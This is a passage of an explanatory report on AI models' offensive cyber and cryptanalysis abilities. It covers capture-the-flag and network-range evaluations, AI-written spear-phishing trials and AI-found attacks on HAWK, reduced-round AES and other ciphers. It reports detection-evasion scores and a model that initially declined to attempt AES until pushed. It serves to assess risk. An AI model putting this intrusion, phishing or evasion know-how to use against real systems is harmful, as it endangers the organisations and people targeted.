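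A flaw in an encryption library can be as bad as a broken cipher for the people it affects. Blessing and colleagues mention a 2020 flaw in GnuTLS, another library, that let any eavesdropper passively decrypt traffic without touching users' machines. People whose software used a different library weren't affected.

### Patch or replace

The class of flaw determines the repair. OpenSSL's developers can correct their code and release an update, and users can keep the same algorithm and usually the same data formats. Users can also switch libraries. BoringSSL's developers removed about 70% of OpenSSL's code when they made their copy, and Blessing and colleagues found that this spared BoringSSL 24 of 59 flaws that affected OpenSSL.

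A vendor cannot fix a broken algorithm by patching its own software. Cryptographers have to agree on a replacement, every library has to add it, and both ends of each connection have to support it. If a headline describes a software flaw as a broken algorithm, people may look for a new cipher when they need to install an update. Describing a broken algorithm as a software flaw is worse, because people may wait for a patch that no vendor can write.

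After a library is patched, the owners of any exposed keys still have to replace them, as they had to after Heartbleed. Some devices can't receive updates, and their owners may have to replace the hardware whether the fault is in the library or the algorithm.

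## Controlled tests of intrusion, phishing and security puzzles

Searches for bugs in OpenSSL and other programs show what AI can find, but they are a poor way to compare models because each group picks its own targets and budget. Evaluators get a fairer comparison by giving every model the same task under the same conditions. They mostly use security puzzles, simulated networks, and phishing emails sent to real people. None of these tests can show whether a model could break a cipher that people rely on.

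### Security puzzles

A capture-the-flag task gives the contestant a program, a server or an encrypted file with a weakness in it. Exploiting the weakness reveals a secret string, the flag, which proves the contestant solved the task. Evaluators like these tasks because a computer can check the answer.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Cryptography was one of six categories, alongside web security, exploitation, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and a miscellaneous group. *Cybench* rated each task by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. With one attempt per task and no hints, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40, or 17.5%. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

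The hardest of the 40 was a cryptography task called Robust CBC. It required several cryptographic insights, and every model failed even with a hint about which known technique to use. The puzzle was designed to be solvable, although it looks like a test of codebreaking. The Cybench team added a working solution to every task and ran it as a check, so none of the tasks required breaking a sound cipher.

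The winning time also indicates that the puzzle must contain a shortcut. Even at 10^15 steps a second, the fastest team could have completed only about 2^66 steps in its 25 hours, far short of the 2^128 needed to try every 128-bit key.

Many security puzzles that involve cryptography can be solved by exploiting a flaw in a library or application instead of breaking the cipher. A puzzle-setter can also invent a weak cipher. Breaking it does count as defeating an algorithm, but not one used in real systems such as those of banks.

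A task that seems to be about defeating a security mechanism may involve no cryptography. In one Cybench task, the contestant has to get past a login that asks for one-time passwords. The solution uses an ordinary username and password left in the program's files, plus a bug in the code that checks the one-time password. In this report's terms, the routes are credentials and other software.

A high cryptography score shows that the model knows the common ways programmers misuse ciphers and can do the calculations that exploit them. This skill would help it find flaws like those in OpenSSL. But the score is almost no evidence that the model can break AES or RSA themselves. Measuring progress against the algorithms requires a purpose-built test, such as CryptanalysisBench.

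Models can now complete most tasks in this kind of test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of just under 100 short tasks, some of them cryptographic. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* then reported expert-level scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That difference is smaller than the one between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so it is not a good reason to rank one model above the other. The scores are also averages across all the skills in the suite, so they don't show how either model did on cryptography.

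The suite's longest tasks, of which there are only six, would take a human expert eight to twelve hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI keeps that limit partly because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to measure their progress.

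OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once in tests by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 100% both for attacking simulated networks and for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Astra's rate for evading detection was 52%, about the same as the 51% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

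These scores exaggerate the danger because a contestant knows that there is a flaw and that somebody has already exploited it, while a real attacker can spend weeks on a program that has no usable flaw. Another test from Irregular removes this advantage by giving the model a goal and current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted weakness. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any at the hardest level.

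Harder targets explain part of the drop from 100% to 38%, so the drop does not measure the effect of planted flaws alone. Still, 86 successes against real products is alarming. Irregular describes new flaws in a database system, a browser and a mobile device, all examples of the "other software" route. The browser attack worked with one of the browser's main protections switched off, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless decided that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

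Tests that use old puzzles can also overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks to reduce this risk, and nearly half of the tasks were released after the training cutoffs of most of the models they tested. However, the competitions' organisers have published detailed solutions, which may well be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

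Other features of these tests make models look weaker than they are. Cybench's main experiment allowed only 15 actions per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that recent models succeed more often with larger token budgets, and a well-funded attacker would use more than 2.5 million tokens. Saturation also hides differences between strong models, because if two models both score 100% on a test, it can't show that one is far better.

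### Simulated networks

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Solving individual puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model can carry out an intrusion, so evaluators use cyber ranges to test this.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines split into four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

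Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones, and AISI published the rest.

| Model and test | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
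|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 runs | None |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

No model had completed either range before April. In that month's test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

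Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with about 7% to 65%. The newer version of Mythos Preview is probably better than the older one, but the scores on The Last Ones alone don't prove it. The newer version's first complete solutions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence.

A long chain of steps also turns small gains in reliability into large gains in success. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 32 is

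P(complete) = *p*^32

A 30% success rate then requires *p* of about 96.3%, and a 60% rate requires about 98.4%. This is only a rough guide, because real models tend to get stuck at particular steps, but it suggests that a modest improvement in *p* could turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

The same arithmetic shows how much the missing defenders matter. AISI's ranges had no security staff watching the network, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Suppose a real network had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, which would end the attack. An intruder would get through 32 steps unnoticed only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of the time. A model that completed the undefended range in 60% of its runs would succeed in about 12%. The 5% is invented, and a model that knew about the alarms might behave more carefully. But Astra's 52% for evasion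 suggests that getting past defences is still a weakness.

AISI accepts this limit and plans to add active defences to its ranges. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had obtained access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, and warns that capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation.

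Ranges can also understate the danger. The success rate on The Last Ones was still rising when models reached the 100-million-token limit. An attacker can also try again if failures don't alert anyone. With a 30% chance each time, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in a target system. Most range tests start from a clean network, so they would miss this.

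Newer models are already doing better on longer scenarios. On Irregular's ten multi-stage operations, Astra averaged a 59% success rate, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten at least once. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2, the best model that anyone can download and run privately, got as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Each GLM-5.2 run cost an estimated $46.

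AISI builds its ranges by arranging machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain. Its published scores count completed steps without separating those that used software flaws from those that used stolen credentials or bad settings. After the April test, AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep logs. These are standard defences against familiar weaknesses, and a model has no reason to attempt cryptanalysis in a range built from such weaknesses. The lack of broken ciphers in these results is therefore not evidence that models can't break them.

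In a separate test, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. The flaws were not planted, which makes this test more realistic than a range. But the searchers were the system's own engineers, who knew enough to direct the models and judge the results, and an outsider would have had a harder time.

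### Phishing trials

Puzzles and ranges contain no employees to deceive, so testing phishing requires human subjects. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers, mainly through flyers and university mailing lists, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. In the group that received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on the link. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts and for emails that an AI system researched and wrote for each recipient, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending.

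The groups were too small to show that AI has caught up with human experts at phishing, although people often cite this result as proof. With about 25 people, a click rate of 54% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 72%. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email about research posts for their whole group, while the AI looked up each person's work and wrote to them individually. The result is better read as showing that individually tailored AI emails did about as well as one good email aimed at students and researchers. The AI's advantage was its cost of about four cents per email. The same individual research and writing took the researchers 34 minutes per person by hand.

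The volunteers were unusually easy targets. They had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and they were expecting "targeted marketing emails", so a message about their research would not have seemed odd. However, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity after signing up, and some of the others may never have opened the email, which would have lowered the click rate. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates and acknowledges that the sample was too small to compare different AI models.

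In a much larger trial, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, August 2026). They used small AI models running on their own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid attention, and gave the models only the results of a web search for each person's email address. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 people, with five minutes to research each person and two to write the email.

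| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Czybik and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% written by people; 3.7% by AI |
| Written by human experts | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (individual emails) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.4% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

The 2026 figures are shares of the emails delivered. Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails, but they divided the 330 clicks by all 3,310 emails sent, while their other rates use only delivered emails. As a share of delivered emails, the AI's rate is 10.4%, about two and a half times the rate for the generic email written by people.

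This ratio probably exaggerates the benefit of personalisation, because everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to a few hundred people who did have public information, in groups of about 100, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of each group clicked. The AI's advantage looks smaller when measured against these more similar people, though the groups are too small to say by how much.

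People with the most material online clicked on the AI's emails about half as often as the others, possibly because the small models wrote vaguer emails when given detailed profiles. These people may also be more alert to phishing, but they were not significantly less likely to click on generic emails.

The human expert did far better than the AI in this trial, whereas the two tied in 2024. Two likely reasons are the weaker models and the expert's individual emails. But the expert needed almost 12 hours to get 24 clicks, or about half an hour per click. At three cents per email, the AI's clicks cost about 30 cents each. An attacker who needs one careless employee out of thousands would choose the AI, but might still prefer the expert for targeting a particular finance director.

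*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that took part in the study, argues that the true effect is probably larger because the models were simple and the staff had been trained and warned. Stronger models would probably write better emails. The warning is a weaker reason, since it went to every group and may have lowered all the click rates without changing the ratio between them. The university also told its spam filter to let the emails through, which a criminal could not arrange. That seems to have mattered little, because the university's filters flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested on them.

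The story in a phishing email can matter as much as who wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3% did so when the email threatened their course registration. That difference is larger than the one between generic and AI-personalised emails in Germany. The drop from 54% to 10% between 2024 and 2026 does not show that AI got worse at phishing, because the recipients, stories and models were all different.

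Some researchers avoid sending deceptive emails to targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cited ethical concerns and instead had participants rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails seemed. This is safer for participants, but people asked to judge an email look at it more carefully than they normally would, so their ratings can't replace click rates.

The phishing trials ended when the victim clicked, and AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. Neither covers the steps in between, when the victim still has to type in a password or run a malicious file and the attacker may have to get past a second login step. Multiplying a click rate by a range score would therefore overstate an attacker's chances, because it would assume that every click leads to access.

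## Published AI attacks on cryptographic algorithms

Since July 2026 there has been direct evidence about whether AI models can break real ciphers, which security puzzles and simulated networks cannot provide. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026), released on 20 July, is a set of real cryptographic algorithms for models to attack. Eight days later Anthropic published attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK and on a shortened version of AES. On 30 November it published papers on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. This work advances cryptanalysis, but none of it lets anyone read a bank customer's traffic.

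"AI cryptanalysis" used to mean training a neural network on samples of a cipher's input and output in the hope that it would learn a pattern. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) contrasts that approach with the 2026 work, in which a language model reads the specification and the research literature, proposes ideas and writes programs to test them, much as a human cryptanalyst would.

### HAWK

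HAWK was a candidate in a US government search for more digital signature schemes that can resist quantum computers. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST announced that HAWK was one of nine candidates advancing to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). HAWK was fast, its signatures took up just 555 bytes, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic. It was also the only one of the nine based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

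Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved, in *HAWK*, that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the HAWK scheme could halve its bits of security, but nobody had found a usable symmetry. Mythos Preview found one, in a project that took about 60 hours from start to verified attack.

Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The human supervisor, who had a background in theoretical computer science, mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the resulting paper by Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis, states that most of the mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted and that the two researchers mainly directed, organised and verified the work.

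| Version | Purpose | Previous best attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for cryptanalysts | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for real use | 2^150 operations | 2^108 operations |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for real use | 2^288 operations | 2^182 operations |

The last two rows are measured in elementary logic operations, so they are not comparable with the first. At 10^15 operations a second, the new attack on HAWK-512 would take about ten billion years.

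Anthropic ran the attack only on HAWK-256. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If the old attack took 2^26 times as many steps, it would have needed about 28,000 years on the same server. The paper's own complexity tables imply a smaller ratio, of 2^22 to 2^24, which would reduce that time to about 1,800 to 7,000 years.

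In the table, HAWK-512 loses 42 of its 150 bits of security, which is less than the common summary that the attack "halved" HAWK's security suggests. The attack roughly halves the size of the hardest calculation, but the table uses a cautious bound on how often the attacker must repeat it. Straznickas and Weis's less cautious estimate puts HAWK-512 at 2^80.8 operations. At the same speed, and ignoring memory requirements, that would take a little under 70 years, which is too thin a margin for a new signature standard.

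Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They confirmed it and saw no straightforward repair that would keep the scheme competitive, so they withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the attack was published.

Cryptographers disagree about how impressive this was. Cong Ling, a mathematician who had been working on his own attacks on HAWK, told NIST's public forum that it was a historic moment in which AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis. Saarinen, who reproduces Ling's message, remarks that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients. Matthew Green, writing on Cryptography Engineering, agreed that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. He found this the worrying part, because AI is good at applying every known tool thoroughly.

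Green's reading seems right. Many algorithms have had less attention than HAWK, and an attacker doesn't need new mathematics if existing methods haven't been fully tried. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) also reports that another team independently attacked HAWK with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using a different mathematical approach, so the result was not a fluke of one model.

### Seven rounds of AES

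AES is a much harder target. Cryptanalysts have studied it since the late 1990s, and each extra round vastly increases the computation an attack needs. The best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list take about 2^16 steps on five rounds, 2^40 on six and 2^100 on seven. AES-128, the version that Mythos Preview attacked, has ten rounds in real use.

At first the model did not attempt an attack, writing that AES was the most-studied block cipher in existence and that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible" and need a lot of prompting. After the model made some progress on six rounds, the researcher asked for seven. Over the next three days, the model received only three more substantive prompts, all of which amounted to telling it not to settle for something easier. It found the central idea at the end of that period and refined the attack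 over the following days, producing about a billion tokens in all. Anthropic describes the discovery as almost entirely autonomous.

That is fair about the cryptography, since the prompts contained none. But people chose the target, refused to let the model change it, and spent roughly $100,000 without knowing whether the attempt would work. The model would have found nothing if left alone, because it gives up on AES immediately.

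The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier attacks it builds on, but it still needs about 2^89 steps. At 10^15 steps a second, it would take almost 20,000 years, compared with 4 to 16 million years for the earlier attacks.

The data requirement is worse. The attacker must persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under one key. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the encrypted replies alone come to

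2^105 × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 × 10^32 bytes

Storing the ciphertexts this attack needs would take about four billion 20-terabyte drives for every person alive. Producing them would take the victim 1.3 billion years, even at 10^15 encryptions a second. The victim would have to do about 65,000 times as much work as the attacker, so making the attacker's part 800 times faster barely changes the total.

An older attack in the CryptanalysisBench list takes 2^99 steps but needs only 2^97 chosen messages. If one adds the victim's encryptions to the attacker's steps, the older attack takes less total work than the new one. But cryptanalysts normally report data and time separately, and by that convention the new attack sets a record for time. The record is modest, and it is almost no evidence about the safety of the full ten rounds.

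### LEA, Serpent and a misleading number

Anthropic then tried other ciphers. LEA is a lightweight cipher for small devices, and Serpent was a runner-up in the late-1990s competition that selected AES. Mythos Preview made far larger gains on shortened versions of both than it had on AES.

| Target | Part attacked | Previous best | New cost | Has the attack run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, at practice size | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps | Yes, in hours on one server |
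| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times slower | 2^89 steps, 2^105 chosen messages | Only in pieces |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 steps, 2^98 pairs of messages | Under 2^30 messages | Yes, in under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | 2^90 decryptions, over 2^70 pairs of messages | No figure given | Anthropic calls it practical |

The LEA attack needs about 17 gigabytes of encrypted data. The earlier attack would have taken about 2,500 years at 10^15 steps a second, and collecting its data would have taken even longer. This is the largest speed-up in the table, but few people noticed it, because the full LEA cipher has 11 more rounds than the attack covers and is far less widely used than AES. Anthropic described the work as preliminary. For instance, it had not yet established exactly how much data the attack needs, and some keys are harder to recover than others.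 The company also mentioned gains of less than tenfold against three other algorithms, including the old hash function SHA-1.

Outsiders have had successes too. Saarinen used AI to extend a recent attack on McEliece, a family of encryption schemes that relies on error-correcting codes, and solved five practice problems from a contest that ended in 2024. The problem whose label suggested it was the hardest, 252, took about six minutes to solve on a laptop. By the contest's deadline, no one had solved a problem labelled higher than 83.

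The bit labels on these problems measure the work required by a crude search that no competent attacker would use, so solving one labelled 252 bits in six minutes does not mean that AI defeated 252 bits of security. Saarinen's method also works only on particular parameter choices. He says the records are not evidence against Classic McEliece, the version that people propose to use.

### Checking what a model has found

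Mythos Preview found the AES attack in one week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They spent several hundred hours checking it, partly because they had to learn the relevant cryptography first. Checking the attack on HAWK was far easier.

The HAWK program computes a working signing key from a public key, signs a message with it, and checks the signature with NIST's reference software. Anyone can repeat the test with a fresh key, so confirming that the attack works doesn't require understanding the mathematics. The Hacker News found no independent reproduction of the run when it checked on 29 July, but the designers' withdrawal later that day largely settled whether the attack worked. The LEA attack can also be verified without understanding the mathematics.

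Nobody can run 2^89 steps, so the AES attack can't be tested by running it in full. Anthropic ran the complete method on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, measured separate pieces of the attack on seven-round AES, and projected the total from those measurements. Without a full run, an error in the projection or a hidden dependence between the pieces could go unnoticed. For this reason, Green doubts how real the speed-up is and thinks it may or may not survive once somebody works out every detail.

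Both Green and Anthropic expect checking results to become the bottleneck. Green wrote that models are good at producing correct results but better at producing misleading ones that look correct. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, helps only partly, because an expert still has to confirm that it proves the theorem that matters.

Human cryptanalysts also make such mistakes, and researchers have begun to use AI to catch them. In June 2026 Ling and three colleagues posted an attack that would have broken HAWK at every size if it had worked. They acknowledged that it depended on four untested assumptions. Saarinen used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to turn the paper into code, which took two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts. The method succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at a toy size and in none of 51 when he doubled the size.

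The lack of any success in 51 attempts proves little by itself, since the earlier success rate would predict fewer than one. The stronger evidence was a roughly 360-fold increase in a quantity that governs how often the method must repeat. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions and published his refutation on 5 July, ten days after the original paper. In August he used AI in a similar way on another claimed advance, a quantum algorithm with consequences for lattices. Three other researchers proved that the algorithm could not work.

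Saarinen expects conferences to start demanding machine-checkable proofs. Unchecked proofs were a problem before AI, since reviewers already accept papers with 50-page proof appendices they aren't required to read, but a large number of AI-written papers will make it worse.

The review bottleneck gives the public limited protection. It slows down results like the one on AES, which nobody can use in practice. Someone with a practical attack doesn't need a referee, because successfully decrypting a message shows that the attack works.

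### CryptanalysisBench

Anthropic chose which of its results to publish, so the published results cannot be used to estimate how often models succeed. Fluri and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, three other universities and Anthropic, built CryptanalysisBench to measure this. It has 191 tasks, nearly all on algorithms that cryptographers submitted to four NIST competitions. Unlike the puzzles in Cybench, these algorithms have no planted weakness.

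For each task, the model gets an algorithm's source code and must write a program that defeats the algorithm, for example by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate machine holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the standard definition of security allows an attacker to make. The benchmark then runs the finished program against new secrets. If guessing would win half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

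The tasks fall into two tiers. The first covers 49 algorithms for which researchers had already published a practical attack. The second covers the other 142, which had no known practical attack, so Fluri and colleagues tested each at full strength and in up to three weakened versions. Each model had two attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once to pass.

| Algorithms attacked | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
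|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already broken | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Weakened: easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Weakened: medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Weakened: hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The full-strength row covers algorithms with no practical attack on record. The five models together broke 14 of these, but Fluri and colleagues found that only two, SpoC and KINDI, had a real flaw in the design. Ten of the other attacks exploited programming errors in the sample code that the designers had submitted. The remaining two exploited gaps in the specification that let a programmer follow it faithfully and still produce an insecure implementation.

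Even on a test built to measure cryptanalysis, the models succeeded mostly by exploiting flaws in the implementation. A score that combined these exploits with algorithm breaks would have overstated the models' skill at cryptanalysis by a factor of seven.

The two real breaks are impressive. Two models independently found the same way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a lightweight cipher that had reached the second round of a NIST competition. KINDI's designers had published a proof that their scheme resisted a certain class of attack, and Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had noticed either flaw before. NIST had not selected either algorithm as a standard.

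High scores on the already broken algorithms are harder to interpret, because a model may be reproducing a published attack from its training data. About 78% of each model's successes there exploited the design rather than the code, but those attacks could also have come from the training data. As a check, the researchers included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose weakness became public in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. They asked six models to attack it under five limits on how much data they could collect. Four succeeded under at least one limit, all by methods weaker than the best published one, and none succeeded under the two strictest. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 pieces of data but failed with an unlimited supply, which suggests that luck strongly affects the results when each model gets so few attempts.

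When models failed, it was usually in carrying out an attack rather than in thinking of one. In many failed runs, they identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program, so time limits held the scores down. No model broke SIKE, although human researchers had shown that a laptop could do it in an hour. The choice of models also held the scores down, because Fluri and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked the tests.

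CryptanalysisBench can score only attacks that finish running, so a result like Anthropic's on seven-round AES would earn no credit. A model could therefore make steady theoretical progress against an important cipher without raising its score.

### The lattice papers

The papers of 30 November concern algorithms that people already use. ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, are NIST's main post-quantum standards, and both are based on lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage.

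According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for its quantum research. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that, for large enough lattices, solves some of the problems behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards much faster than any earlier method. The algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure that these standards give their lattices for efficiency.

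The full headline of the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) also describes the encryption as protecting the internet. Each word is defensible, but the headline would still mislead readers because the algorithm is faster only *asymptotically*, meaning that its advantage appears as the problem grows without limit.

In an invented example, the old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²). The second formula grows far more slowly, so a mathematician would rightly call the new attack a breakthrough.

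| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^512 steps | 2^2,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^3,380 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 steps | 2^5,120 steps |

The new attack is far slower than the earlier one at the sizes people use. It becomes faster somewhere between sizes 4,096 and 8,192, where neither attack could ever finish.

Anthropic shared its results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are themselves far from practical. Attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. At 10^15 operations a second, 2^1000 operations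 would take about 10^278 years, and nobody has yet built a quantum computer at the necessary scale.

Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by combining more pieces of that size, whereas the algorithm's speed-up appears when the pieces get bigger.

Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a hurried change than through this attack. But he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks the standards, and CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It is not known whether any improvement will reduce the computing resources the attack needs at the sizes used in practice. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic still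 considers both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available, though the work has lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). For that to work, people have to hear about the attacks that failed, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems held out and how much effort they spent on each. The amount of effort matters because a capable model's failure is informative after $100,000 of searching but not after ten minutes.

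### Green's assessment, before and after December

Green commented on the HAWK and AES results the day after Anthropic published them. He thought the HAWK result mattered a great deal, because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and now almost certainly would not. He called the AES result "much, much less interesting". Symmetric ciphers like AES looked sturdy to him because models had not yet shown the groundbreaking intuition needed to break them. He thought that if models ever acquired it, they could probably also help design stronger ciphers.

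He was less sure of public-key cryptography, especially the newer schemes based on problems involving lattices and error-correcting codes. He found the timing reassuring, because the world was already replacing its public-key algorithms and the choice of replacements could still change.

The large gains on LEA and Serpent count a little against his view of symmetric ciphers. They show that models can greatly improve on existing attacks, at least for ciphers that human experts have studied less closely than AES. But the attacks fall 11 rounds short of full LEA and 26 short of full Serpent, and no published AI result threatens the full version of any widely used symmetric cipher.

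Events in December supported his view of public-key cryptography, perhaps sooner than he expected. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses their unreleased models had found have always existed in the mathematics of cryptography now in use. The details remain secret. Both companies support a faster move to post-quantum standards as the remedy. Those standards replace public-key algorithms and leave ciphers like AES in place, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography, though the companies do not say so.

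If that is right, the trouble was unexpected, because Green had worried most about the newer problems. The companies say that the weaknesses do not affect the new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that people were confusing the weaknesses with the lattice papers. Someone who does so could easily make the mistake of delaying the move to ML-KEM because "AI broke lattices" and staying with the older algorithms that the warning is most likely about.

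Green's argument about timing has become more complicated. The old algorithms look weaker than they did in July, which makes the move away from them more urgent, but confidence in their lattice-based replacements has slipped slightly. CIRG therefore recommends continuing the move, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining algorithms that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

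## Official statements about weaknesses not yet published

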